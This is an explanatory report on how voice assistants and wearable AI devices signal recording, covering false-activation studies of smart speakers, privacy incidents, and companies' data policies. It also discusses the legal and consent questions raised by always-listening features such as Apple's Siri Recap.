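A larger, moving signal gets more attention, but it also interrupts people. In *Are my Apps Peeking?*, Hassib, Abdelmoteleb and Khamis (2020) asked 15 people to read articles on a phone that signalled camera use four to six times per article. The signal was a notification, a coloured frame around the screen or a small live camera preview. Participants found the notification easiest to understand. The frame annoyed them least but was the hardest to understand, and the preview annoyed them most. All but one disliked signals with sound.

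Participants gave those ratings after a short session, and an assistant that woke dozens of times a day would annoy people much more. The researchers warn of a "crying wolf" problem, in which too many alerts lead people to ignore them all. The successful pop-up in the 2023 phone experiment carries the same risk. It suits an unexpected use of the microphone, which justifies an interruption, but would be a poor way to announce every request to an assistant.

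A signal could instead appear where people are already looking. *PointAloud* (2026) presents a design tool that captures what users say as they work and indicates this beside the mouse pointer. Users said the signal was reassuring and didn't distract them. But they had chosen to think aloud, so the study didn't test whether people would notice it. The approach also needs a screen and a pointer.

For people away from the screen, Portnoff and colleagues suggest a much brighter light or a sound, though people would not hear the sound if the computer were muted or headphones were plugged in. They also propose a camera-shaped light, which might help people understand what it means, and a light that blinks when recording starts and then stays steady. The blinking light is sensible because people either looked at the light quickly or missed it. For ambient capture, the light could blink again at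 intervals or whenever someone new entered the room, giving late arrivals a chance to notice it. Blinking when someone enters would require sensing to detect them.

Portnoff and colleagues and the eye-tracking researchers also suggest signals that grow stronger when a person is concentrating. The games show why this would be useful. But the device would have to measure the user's concentration, and if it did so by eye tracking, the camera would have to be on before the device could set the indicator's brightness.

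## What smart speakers recorded in use, and what followed

Like a laptop's camera light, the light that shows a smart speaker is sending sound is small and easy to miss. Missing it does little harm when someone has just said the wake word. But when the speaker activates by mistake, the light may be the only sign that it is sending a conversation to its maker.

Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says that an Echo stores and sends no audio unless it detects the wake word or somebody presses a button. But a speaker can mistakenly detect a wake word that nobody said. In 2019 and 2020, two research teams measured how often this happens.

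### Playing television to smart speakers

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) put seven speakers in a sound-insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of Netflix shows at roughly the volume of a casual conversation. The shows contained about a million words of dialogue. The speakers were four Amazon Echo Dots, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. The team played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where the Invoke was not on sale.

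The team looked for activations by using a camera to detect when the speakers lit up, checking the activation logs that Amazon and Google show their customers, and recording bursts of outgoing traffic with a router. They counted an activation as false if the subtitles around it did not contain the exact wake word.

In the American tests, the Invoke woke falsely at 54 different points in the shows, an older Echo Dot listening for "Echo" at 53, and the HomePod at 51. Even on the worst devices, half of the false activations lasted about four seconds or less. The longest tenth lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod and nine on the Google speaker, long enough to capture a sentence or two of private conversation.

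In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers, including three that listen for Chinese wake words and one that listens for German. They placed the speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and taped a light sensor over each indicator. The main test used 13 sets of English speech, each 24 hours long. Five came from television series, four from news programmes and four from collections that engineers use to develop speech recognition.

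Researchers played each set of recordings twice, then replayed every suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers discarded cases in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". The remaining triggers were often words or phrases that sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of noise without speech or music did not activate any of the speakers.

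### What a rate means for a household

The table gives the 2020 counts for the English wake words. The last column shows estimated false activations in a household where the television plays near the speaker four hours a day.

| Wake word | All 13 sets (312 hours) | Television series (120 hours) | Dinner parties (24 hours) | Estimated false activations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 100 | 31 | 1 | 190–380 |
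| Computer | 80 | 31 | 3 | 190–380 |
| Amazon | 67 | 38 | 10 | 230–460 |
| Echo | 43 | 18 | 0 | 110–220 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 3 | 7 | 18–37 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 2 | 1 | 12–24 |
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 94 | 1 | 570–1,140 |

For "Alexa", the researchers found 31 triggers in 120 hours of television, which they played twice. If each trigger woke the speaker on only one of the two playings, the rate is 31 ÷ 240, or 0.13 times an hour. If each woke it both times, the rate is 0.26. At four hours a day, that is about 190 to 380 activations a year.

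This assumes that the household watches similar English-language shows at a similar volume and distance, that the speaker behaves as it did in 2020, and that nothing else in the day wakes it. It leaves out the "Alexanders" and any trigger that did not recur in ten replays.

Television dialogue may not represent conversation at home well. The dinner-party recordings, made in real homes with four people at the table, are the closest material in either study to ordinary conversation. In 24 hours of recordings, they woke the "Alexa" speaker once and the Google speaker seven times, more than all the television series did. These counts are too small to support a yearly figure, but they suggest that a speaker that television rarely wakes by mistake may wake more often during real conversation.

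The two studies also disagree about Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found 51 false activations across two playings of 134 hours, or at least 0.19 an hour. The television result from Schönherr and colleagues works out at between 0.008 and 0.017 an hour. For the same household, the first rate would mean nearly 280 false activations a year and the second a dozen or two. Schönherr's team wrote that the Dubois study confirmed their results, which is true of the general picture but hardly of the HomePod.

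Part of the gap must come from the counting rules. Dubois's team counted activations that happened only once, and most of the activations they recorded recurred in fewer than a quarter of the playings. Schönherr's team dropped anything that didn't recur in the replays, and their Apple triggers were among the less repeatable. The shows, rooms and software versions differed too, so neither study is a good basis for choosing a brand.

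The press mostly used larger numbers. Abril (2020), in *Smart speakers can mistakenly record audio nearly 20 times per day*, reported preliminary findings from Dubois's team. The team later told readers that an improved analysis had superseded those findings. The published paper's best-known figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, is also easy to mistake for an average. It is the rate for the worst pairing of speaker and show, the "Echo" speaker during *Riverdale*.

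Both sets of counts are also somewhat unstable. When Dubois and colleagues replayed the triggering scenes about three months later, the Echo Dots no longer reacted to many that had woken them before. Amazon may have updated its detector, or the speakers may have adapted to the audio. *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers*, the 2022 journal version of the other study, by Schönherr and colleagues, describes a public dataset of more than 350 verified triggers, whereas the 2020 version had promised more than 1,000.

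### What left the speaker

A false activation doesn't always send much audio. On an Echo whose software Schönherr and colleagues reverse-engineered, the local detector gave each sound a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.57, the speaker turned on its light and began streaming to Amazon, where a larger system checked for the wake word again. If that system didn't detect it, the stream stopped after a second or two. By then Amazon had received the supposed wake word and about half a second of the audio before it.

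If the larger system made the same mistake, the speaker could easily send ten seconds of sound or more. The larger system repeated the mistake for about half of the false triggers for most wake words, but for only 8 of 197 for Cortana. In the household above, half of the "Alexa" activations would be roughly 95 to 190 a year. At ten seconds each, Amazon would receive roughly 16 to 32 minutes of unintended sound a year.

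The threshold fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out then. A lower threshold spares the owner from shouting over a song but makes the speaker more likely to wake for something else. Google let owners adjust this sensitivity themselves from April 2020, which seems a fair way to settle the trade-off, at least for the person who controls the settings.

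Both studies found that the speakers' lights were generally a reliable sign of recording. Dubois and colleagues found that the camera and the company logs agreed on more than 96% of false activations for every Amazon and Google device. Only four activations seen on camera were missing from the logs, although the traffic suggested that three had sent audio. Schönherr's team decrypted the Echo's traffic and confirmed that it sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other speakers, except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload near misses with the light off.

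So on most of these speakers, the light accurately showed when the device was recording. But when Amazon's servers rejected a false wake word, the light went out within about two seconds, and the laboratory experiments give little reason to think that people across the room would have seen it.

### Newer assistants

Both playback studies predate assistants built on large language models, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of Alexa+ or its rivals. The closest recent evidence comes from company logs, which don't measure the same thing.

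In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) of Samsung used 3,667 interactions from an unnamed commercial voice assistant to test a filter. Human annotators labelled 1,309 of them (36%) as unintentional. The researchers don't present the interactions as a random sample of everyday use, so we can't conclude that a third of activations are accidental.

The filter uses a large language model to judge from the transcript whether somebody meant to address the assistant, and it learns from reactions such as "stop" or a repeated command. At one setting it caught 41% of the unintentional activations, so most still got through, and it wrongly blocked 2% of clear requests. It wrongly blocked 6.5% of requests with background noise, unclear pronunciation or similar problems. The transcript of a false activation can be a sensible sentence, and Saraswat and colleagues point out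 that it may not show that the speaker was talking to somebody else or was on television.

An assistant without a wake word can also record speech that wasn't meant for it. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. Its microphone opens when the wearer touches the screen or when the assistant starts a conversation, for example with a reminder to drink. Over six months, the assistant failed to understand about 6–7% of requests. After the researchers removed duplicates and mid-conversation replies from these, 3,030 utterances remained, of which 71% were unintended. The unintended utterances tended to be long fragments of background speech.

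That assistant used older language software, which usually abandoned the request when it received such a fragment. A system built on a large language model can produce a plausible reply to almost anything. Fairly inexpensive playback tests could show whether this makes accidents easier to notice, because the speaker answers, or more harmful, because it might act.

### Three failures that were not about the wake word alone

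The best-known incidents show how a speaker can fail, but not how often this happens. Amazon had sold more than 100 million Alexa devices by 2019, according to Schönherr and colleagues, so one family's bad experience is compatible with almost any failure rate. Incidents are also reported only when somebody notices them, so the failures that are hardest to notice are the least likely to be reported.

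In October 2017, a journalist reviewing Google's Home Mini before its release found that it kept switching itself on and had stored thousands of recordings. The fault was in a touch panel on top of the speaker, not the wake-word detector. Pressing the panel started the assistant, and it was registering touches that nobody had made. Dubois and colleagues cite this as a case in which audio went to Google continuously. Google said the fault affected a small number of units and removed the touch control from all of them. Although the trigger failed, the activity log worked and showed the reviewer what had been stored.

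In May 2018, an employee of a man in Portland, Oregon, told the man's family that he had received a recording of a conversation in their home from their Amazon Echo. Amazon said the Echo had misheard the conversation several times in a row. It had woken at a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then heard a request to send a message. It had asked aloud who should receive the message, matched the background talk to a name in the contact list, and taken a further word as confirmation. The family said they had heard no warning. Amazon called the chain of events unlikely and said it was working to make it even less likely.

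If Amazon's account is right, the Echo asked for consent twice and both times mistook other conversation for consent. Spoken confirmation is a weak safeguard against false activation because a device that wakes by mishearing speech can mishear a confirmation too. OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to approve certain actions on the screen, which avoids this problem.

Nest Secure, a home alarm system, contained a microphone that its published specifications had never listed. Owners found out in February 2019, when Google announced that the system would now respond to voice commands. Google said that the omission was an error, that it had never meant to keep the microphone secret, and that the microphone had been off until owners enabled the new feature. Nothing malfunctioned, and no evidence has emerged that the microphone recorded anybody. But an owner who would never have put a speaker in a bedroom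 might well have put an alarm there, and none of the controls described so far helps a person who doesn't know that a device has a sensor.

### People who listened to the recordings

Owners could imagine a computer processing their requests, but fewer imagined an employee listening to them. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon workers listened to what people told Alexa. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported the same about Google, and *The Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard confidential details in Siri recordings. Schönherr and colleagues cite all three reports and describe the public reaction as an uproar.

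The makers wanted transcripts so they could correct their software. In an opinion piece defending the practice, Digital Trends pointed out that Amazon had said on its website that it used requests to train its speech recognition. Digital Trends asked how else the company could improve its product, and argued that anyone who buys such a device has already traded privacy for convenience.

The first point is reasonable, since a machine can't reliably label its own errors. The second doesn't hold for false activations. Owners who let Amazon study their requests have not agreed to let it study their arguments at home, and their guests have not agreed to any recording. Reviewers also look for recordings that the software handled badly, which include accidental ones.

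Disclosure failed here because a sentence about "training our systems" doesn't tell an ordinary reader that a person may listen. The companies moved quickly once the reports were out. At the start of August, Google paused its review of European recordings while regulators investigated. A few days later Amazon gave Alexa users a way to refuse human review, and at the end of the month Apple apologised and announced changes. In June 2020, a press release about Schönherr's study still described employees transcribing and checking falsely triggered snippets (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020), although the study itself reports that many companies had paused the work.

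### Opting in, and deleting

Amazon's 2019 change let people opt out, whereas Apple now asks them to opt in. The October 2026 version of Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* sets out what people agree to when they do. Apple may store the audio and transcripts of everything they say to Siri for up to two years, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. Apple employees may review a small share, which Apple can keep for longer. Only employees may hear the audio, and reviewers may also see related details such as the names of contacts.

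Opting in is the better rule, because a person who never opens the settings stays opted out. It works less well for shared devices, because the choice somebody makes while setting up an iPhone also applies to any new Apple device with Siri that they connect to it later. Somebody may opt in while thinking only of their phone, and that choice can then cover a kitchen speaker, where other people talk too. The owner can change the setting for each device, but has to remember that it exists.

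Deletion tools varied by company when Schönherr and colleagues compared them in 2020. Amazon and Google let customers delete recordings one at a time, by date or all at once, and offered to erase them automatically after 3 or 18 months. Apple let people delete all their recordings but not listen to them first. Microsoft said it would keep voice data for as long as necessary. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) still recommends the Amazon and Google logs as among the few practical protections users have.

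These logs are useful for finding false activations, which Amazon labelled as audio "not intended for Alexa". But owners have to search for them among hundreds of real requests, and few people ever delete any recordings. Schönherr's team suggested a separate view for probable false activations. This would be easy to build, and a company confident in its detector would have little reason not to offer it.

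A log can also harm other people in the house, because an owner who checks what the company holds can see what everyone else said. In an earlier interview study that Schönherr and colleagues summarise, two participants had used the recordings to monitor people who happened to use their speaker.

### Settlements and rules

In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of breaking a federal children's privacy law by keeping children's voice recordings and location data for years, and of failing to erase everything when parents asked, despite promising to. Amazon paid $25 million to settle the case, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon drops ‘Do Not Send Voice Recordings’ setting with AI upgrade*.

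Later coverage sometimes treats the accusations as established. The blog post *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon* quotes an Ars Technica article that calls them a "revelation". Amazon denied breaking the law, and because it settled, no court decided whether it had. The case is good evidence of what regulators believed they could prove and what they would penalise. It covered children's deliberate requests as well as any accidental recordings, so it does not show how often speakers wake by mistake.

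Apple and Google have each agreed to settle US class actions over recordings that followed false activations of their assistants. Both companies deny wrongdoing. The settlements give device owners modest payments but disappoint researchers, because a trial might have made the companies' own false-activation rates public.

Dubois and colleagues note that the EU's data-protection regulation requires "data protection by design", and they doubt whether a device that records without anybody's authorisation complies. They also point out that a speaker can wake and record a visitor who never saw the privacy policy, even though the owner may have accepted it. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued guidelines on voice assistants. Under these guidelines, a company that discovers it has processed somebody's data by accident should check that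 it has a legal basis for each use, and delete the data if it doesn't.

A company "discovers" an accidental recording by examining it, with software or a human reviewer, so a rule meant to get rid of such recordings gives the company a reason to look at them. Checking the wake word on the device avoids this because rejected sounds never leave it. Both research teams recommended this approach in 2020, and Apple has since moved its voice trigger onto the device.

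### The option that Amazon withdrew

In 2025, by contrast, Amazon removed a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had let some Echo owners have the speaker process their commands itself. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that Amazon announced the change by email on 14 March, apparently only to owners who had switched the setting on. From 28 March, their speakers would send every command to Amazon's servers.

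Amazon said it removed the setting because Alexa+, its new generative-AI assistant, needs the cloud. Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*, adds that the company also wants to finally make a profit from Alexa. Both reasons could be true, but the technical one doesn't explain why owners with no interest in Alexa+ had to lose the setting, a complaint that KIRO 7 found among Echo owners on Reddit.

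When Amazon removed local voice processing from the affected Echo speakers, it moved them to a setting called "Don't Save Recordings". Under this setting, Amazon's servers receive each command and delete the recording after processing it, according to SC Media's *Amazon to remove local voice processing for Echo devices*. Some reports therefore overstated the change when they said owners had no way left to keep recordings out of Amazon's storage. Owners kept that option but can no longer stop the speaker from sending recordings to Amazon. This matters for false activations, because a speaker that processed speech locally could keep an accidental recording in the house, whereas now the recording reaches Amazon before Amazon deletes it.

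Refusing storage also makes the assistant less useful. People who don't let Amazon save their recordings lose voice ID, which tells members of a household apart and personalises the answers. Amazon may need stored samples to recognise a voice, but it could presumably keep those samples without keeping every request.

Amazon defended the decision by saying that fewer than 0.03% of its customers used the old setting. But most Echo owners never had the choice. The setting existed on only three Echo models, in the United States, with the language set to English, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Owners who had the setting still had to find it in a menu, so the low figure is weak evidence of how many people would have kept their recordings at home if Amazon had asked them during set-up.

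Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, describes the email as a warning that owners "must now consent" to sending their recordings. "Consent" is a strange word here, since owners could refuse only by no longer talking to the speaker. An owner who wants to send nothing can still press the mute button, but the wake word then stops working. In the interview study that Schönherr's team summarise, most people preferred to unplug the speaker, partly because they didn't trust the button.

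## Wearable assistants that listen or watch throughout the day

Some wearable assistants are designed to pick up conversations that nobody addressed to them, whereas a smart speaker that sends such a conversation to its maker does so in error. Owners also carry wearables into shops, offices and other people's homes, where the people nearby usually don't know that the device is listening and can't turn it off.

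Apple's Audio Intelligence, announced in September 2026 for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, is a well-documented example. Two of its four features have caused little argument. One alerts the wearer to sirens, alarms and doorbells, which is especially useful to deaf people, and the other names the music playing nearby. The disputed features are Live Rewind, which shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text, and Siri Recap, which summarises conversations through the day.

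In early December 2026, Siri Recap and Live Rewind were available only in test software. Apple gave developers a first version on 3 November (Snell, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026) and began public testing two days later (MacRumors, *First iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available*, 2026). A release candidate, normally the last version before the public update, followed on 7 December (Levytam, *Apple Releases watchOS 27.3, tvOS 27.3, and visionOS 27.3 Release Candidates*, 2026). Apple plans to keep the "beta" label on both features at launch. It won't offer them to anyone under 18, to users in China or, at first, to users in the European Union.

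### Fifteen seconds on request

Live Rewind is for the moment when someone misses a name or half hears a question. Apple's and Snell's accounts together give this sequence:

1. While the feature is on, sound from the microphone flows into a rolling buffer inside the watch's secure exclave.
2. The wearer double-presses the Digital Crown, the knob on the side of the watch.
3. The watch chimes, even if it is on silent or connected to headphones. An animation fills the display, and a microphone mark appears.
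4. The watch passes the buffered audio to the wearer's iPhone, which turns it into text and sends the text back.
5. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. Either choice sends the text to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system.

Apple says that Live Rewind "only activates" when the wearer double-presses the crown. The writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Audio Intelligence*, had the impression that the feature always runs in the background and gives notice only when the wearer asks for the text. Both are partly right, because the audio buffer has to fill before the wearer presses the crown, but transcription starts only afterward.

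The chime comes too late to warn a colleague, but if she recognizes it, she will know that somebody's wrist device now holds her last few sentences, and she can ask the wearer not to save them. Few people will know what the chime means in the first months.

### Notes on a whole day

Siri Recap has a longer data path and needs no button press for each conversation.

1. The wearer turns the feature on and sets a schedule by time or place, such as "only at work", or starts and stops it by hand.
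2. During those hours, a small model on the watch checks whether people are speaking nearby. It transcribes nothing at this stage, according to the passage of Apple's privacy paper that appears in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*.
3. If the model detects a conversation, the audio enters a protected buffer in the watch's exclave.
4. The watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the exclave on the paired iPhone. The phone transcribes it, then cuts the transcript to less than half its length by removing filler words, repetition and signs of tone. Both devices delete the audio.
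5. The phone sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute along with some context. Fortuna (2026), in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, lists calendar entries, whatever is playing, and rough places such as "home" or "grocery store", but no GPS coordinates.
6. The servers filter out certain sensitive content, write a summary and return it. Apple says they store nothing.
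7. The summary appears in the Siri app. The wearer can have summaries delete themselves within seven days, or save them for longer.

Fortuna, who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, respects this engineering. If it works as Apple describes, a subpoena or a full copy of the phone's storage should produce no audio, because none exists. Outsiders have also begun to test the server side. Glenn Fleishman reports in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) that one researcher found a flaw in Private Cloud Compute and received $150,000, Apple's highest reward for such a report. The system wasn't perfect, but the discovery shows that people outside Apple can examine it.

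According to Snell, the filter for sensitive information runs on the servers, so a card number that another person reads aloud may leave the phone before the filter can remove it. Apple also warns that the filter may miss some sensitive content.

### Who gets the signal

The two features differ most in whom they notify.

| | Live Rewind | Siri Recap |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A double press each time | A schedule, or a switch in Control Center |
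| Signal to people nearby | Chime, full-screen animation and microphone mark | None in Apple's description |
| Signal to the wearer | The same, then the text | Notices when it starts and stops, and an evening reminder on the iPhone |
| What leaves the wearer's devices | Nothing, unless the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it | Condensed text and context |
| What the wearer can keep | Up to 15 seconds of speech, word for word | A summary |

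Apple includes the signal in the feature that takes 15 seconds but not in the one that can run all day. A practical reason is that few people would put up with a chime all day. A mark on the watch face wouldn't help much, even if the exclave drew it as securely as the one on the MacBook Neo, because the display faces the wearer and is often under a sleeve.

The watch already detects when a conversation begins, so it could give one short signal then. A talkative wearer might set it off dozens of times a day, and some of those signals would be mistakes. That is a real drawback, though Apple accepted a similar one when it made the Live Rewind chime impossible to silence.

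### A weekend with the test version

Apple's case for Recap is based on a few design choices. The wearer has to opt in, and neither device keeps audio. The summaries don't label speakers, although they can include a name somebody said aloud. Recap pauses while the wearer listens to something through headphones, and Apple says it favours conversations the wearer is taking part in. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) presents Recap as an alternative to gadgets that record entire conversations.

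Joseph Cox, a reporter at the technology site 404 Media, installed the test software and wore a Series 12 through the Thanksgiving weekend. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) reports that much of what the watch collected was dull, such as cooking plans and talk about a video game. The watch also summarised a therapy session that Cox's partner had, with specifics of what was said, and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room, and the partner said "Oh Jesus" on seeing the screen.

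On the Monday, Cox chatted with a barista and sat in a corner of the café to write. About ten minutes later, a summary of the chat appeared, including how the barista had got a game cheaply. Recap then summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details.

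Cox treats the café result as a failure of Apple's design, and quotes Apple's statement that Recap uses signals such as the length and clarity of speech to "prioritize" the wearer's own conversations. But the result may be closer to normal operation than Cox suggests. Apple says that Recap summarises whichever conversation is most audible to the wearer, and that it will summarise a lecture in a quiet room, where the wearer may not speak at all. A wearer typing silently in a café has no conversation to prioritise, so Recap summarises the clearest speech within range, which in this case is the barista's.

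Much of the therapy session could also be kept under Apple's published rules. The company's examples of omitted material are financial data, government identifiers, login details, some personal identifiers, hateful speech and language that promotes self-harm, but not health information. A filter built to that list could remove a bank account number from the session and keep the patient's discussion of their mental health.

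While Apple's documents describe the intended behaviour, Cox, a reporter, found strangers' talk in the summaries during a weekend of ordinary wear, without any special equipment. This shows that it can happen but not how often, because nobody counted the conversations near Cox that the watch ignored. A different café, or a narrower schedule set by the wearer, could produce a very different result. The software was also unfinished, and Apple issued its release candidate five days after Cox's article came out.

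The playback method that researchers used on smart speakers would suit this question well. They could put the watch on a stand, play two conversations at measured volumes, and count how often the wrong one reached the summary. They would have to supply the recordings themselves, since the watch keeps nothing to compare with its summaries. TechSpot similarly notes that deleting the audio makes a summary's accuracy harder to verify. Apple advises users to confirm important details with the people involved. This is sound advice, but it is awkward to follow when those people are strangers.

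### The light on camera glasses

A signal is easier to notice on camera glasses than on a watch, because people tend to look at the face of whoever is talking to them. Since the first Ray-Ban model in 2021, Meta's glasses have had an outward-facing light that comes on when the wearer takes a picture or records video.

In September 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and its Italian counterpart questioned whether the light on Facebook's glasses gave people effective notice. They said that people can generally see a phone when somebody films with it, whereas the glasses had only a very small light, and that Facebook had not shown them thorough field testing of it. The later eye-tracking and phone experiments strengthen their concern, since people missed small signals on screens directly in front of them. The light is easier to notice in a face-to-face conversation than the signals were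 in those experiments, but someone across a café isn't looking at the wearer's glasses at all.

TechRadar describes wearers drilling out the recording light to record discreetly, and says that some public spaces have banned the glasses. Wiring the light to the camera protects a laptop's owner from an intruder's software, but it doesn't stop the owner of the glasses from removing the light. To prevent recording without it, the camera would have to check that the light is intact and visible, and shut off if it isn't.

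Changing what the light means could matter more than tampering with it, because the change would affect every pair sold. In July 2026, *The Next Version of Meta's AI Glasses Will Activate the Camera* (fria, 2026), a notice on the forum of the advice site Privacy Guides, relayed a report that Meta's next model would use its camera for AI features without turning on the light. The notice was second-hand and the product had not been released, so this is evidence only of a reported plan.

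As with HomeView's light, the argument for such a design is that a signal has one clear meaning if it is used only during filming, rather than staying on all day.

The argument is weaker for glasses than for a display in someone's hall. HomeView checks for a few enrolled people and keeps the raw images inside an exclave. Glasses capture strangers in the street, and describing a scene takes far more of the image than checking for a familiar face. If the glasses send that image to a company's servers, the comparison no longer holds, because a picture of a bystander has left the device while the light is off.

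Letting the camera run without the light for one purpose would also weaken the light as a security measure. The light could not be hardwired to the camera, and fria argues that an attacker may find a way to record without it as well.

The same question applies to Google. Klosowski writes that both companies' glasses can record whatever the wearer is looking at or use AI to describe it. If the light comes on only for recording, bystanders have no sign that the AI is describing what the wearer sees, which is the use an always-present assistant would make most often. In comparing the two brands, whether the light comes on for both uses matters more to bystanders than how bright it is.

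### Recorders that leave consent to the wearer

Amazon's Bee devices go further than Apple's watch. According to Klosowski, they can record and transcribe everything. Plaud, which makes small wearable recorders, including one that can be worn as a pendant, is also open about recording.

Plaud and Bee both make the owner responsible for other people's consent. Fortuna reports that Plaud tells its customers to obtain any consent the law requires, and that Bee makes the wearer responsible for data about children. According to Hudson (2026), Plaud also forbids its paid promoters to show anyone secretly recording a conversation. Hudson comments that the company knows how bad covert use looks, but that the hardware works the same way regardless of the marketing rules.

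Fortuna finds nothing comparable to Plaud's instruction in Apple's privacy paper, though Apple's support page asks wearers to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive". This wording is gentler than telling customers they may need permission, and less useful to someone who has never heard of recording laws. Fleishman, whom Tsai also quotes, called Apple's need for such a warning "the surest sign the features shouldn't be released in this form".

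### One party's consent, or everyone's

American law on recording conversations varies by state. Under **one-party consent**, a person may record a conversation if at least one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. Under **all-party consent**, every participant must agree. Federal law generally requires only one party's consent, according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster (MoFo). California, Washington and New Hampshire require all-party consent, according to Dellinger (2026), in *State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch*. Some states also have different rules for phone calls and in-person conversations.

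The table applies the two rules to three of the conversations from Cox's weekend, assuming that a summary legally counts as a recording. The results depend heavily on who is talking.

| Conversation | Under one-party consent | Under all-party consent |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and the barista | Cox's own consent is enough | The barista must agree too |
| The barista and other customers | One of them must agree | All of them must agree |
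| The partner's phone call | The partner or the other caller must agree | Both must agree |

Under the one-party rule, usually the permissive one, a wearer's consent covers only conversations they are part of. A watch that picks up only its owner's conversations therefore raises a legal question in some states, while one that also picks up other people's may raise it in every state.

These laws generally protect only conversations that people can reasonably expect to be private. California's rule, for instance, covers confidential conversations. A barista talking across a counter may have little protection, because anyone in the queue could listen. A therapy session or a phone call behind a closed door is much more likely to be protected.

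The table's assumption is also in dispute. Apple says there is nothing to hand over to anyone who asks "because no recording exists". *AI recording wearables are quietly listening to everyone in Silicon Valley* reports that the maker of another wearable, Buddi, openly says it transcribes without recording audio in the hope of staying in a legal grey area. The article also quotes Catherine Crump, a technology-law expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who warns that people who record without everyone's consent could face criminal penalties.

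Avoiding the word "recording" may not be enough to satisfy the law. California's statute applies to anyone who uses a device to "eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential conversation, and a device can eavesdrop without saving a sound file. The privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein warned of legal trouble in many states on the day Apple announced the features (*Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, 2026). The blogger Dr. Drang, also quoted by Tsai, asks whether a transcription isn't itself "a type of saving".

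Lawsuits over meeting software may give the first answers. Plaintiffs in California are suing Otter.ai, which makes a meeting transcription tool. Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes (2026), lawyers who advise businesses, explain one claim, that the tool is legally a third party to the conversation. If a court agrees, the company is listening in, unlike when one of the people talking uses their own tape recorder. MoFo describes another claim, based on a federal law that withdraws the one-party exception when somebody intercepts a conversation in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs say Otter did so by training its own models on what people said.

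Apple's design would make both claims harder to bring against Apple, because the company can't read the text on its servers and says it uses the text only to produce the summary. This doesn't protect the wearer, who switched the feature on. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) concludes that owners are responsible for complying with state laws. Dr. Drang thinks this is unfair to someone who innocently makes a transcript with Apple's encouragement, and suggests that Apple should cover its customers' legal costs. No court appears to have ruled on a summary made without stored audio. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) says that the law on AI notes in general lags behind the technology.

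New Hampshire's Department of Justice told 404 Media that its privacy unit is reviewing the features and has been in touch with Apple, as Cox (2026) reports in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*. Although the headline refers to multiple attorneys general, New Hampshire is the only state in the article that confirms a review. The attorney general's office in Illinois invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's didn't reply. Apple gave 404 Media no statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Hampshire DOJ Reviews Apple Watch Live Rewind and Siri Recap* (2026). The review could produce an official view on whether a summary counts, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

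### Whether owners can agree for everyone else

Critics of these devices would object to them even if every state allowed them, because the wearer gives consent instead of the people nearby. The wearer controls every permission in Audio Intelligence, and is the one who opts in, sets the schedule, reads the notices and deletes the summaries. In Leancrew's *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026), Dr. Drang argues that Apple now has to explain how it protects people who aren't its customers. Hudson adds that those people didn't buy the watch and may not know it exists.

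Apple describes several of its choices as protections for people nearby. It compares a recap to the notes someone might jot down after a conversation. Nobody needs permission to remember what a friend said or to write it in a diary. A short summary that names no speaker and disappears within a week arguably intrudes less than a detailed diary entry kept for life.

The comparison with note-taking works for conversations the wearer had and paid attention to. It fails in the café, because nobody can write down what they didn't hear. It also leaves out the effort of taking notes. Em, a privacy activist Whittaker interviewed, accepts that anyone can take notes on every conversation, but says that this technology "normalizes it happening at all time and in every context". Most people don't write notes on a chat with a barista, and a device that does it for them removes the inconvenience that used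 to keep such remarks from being recorded.

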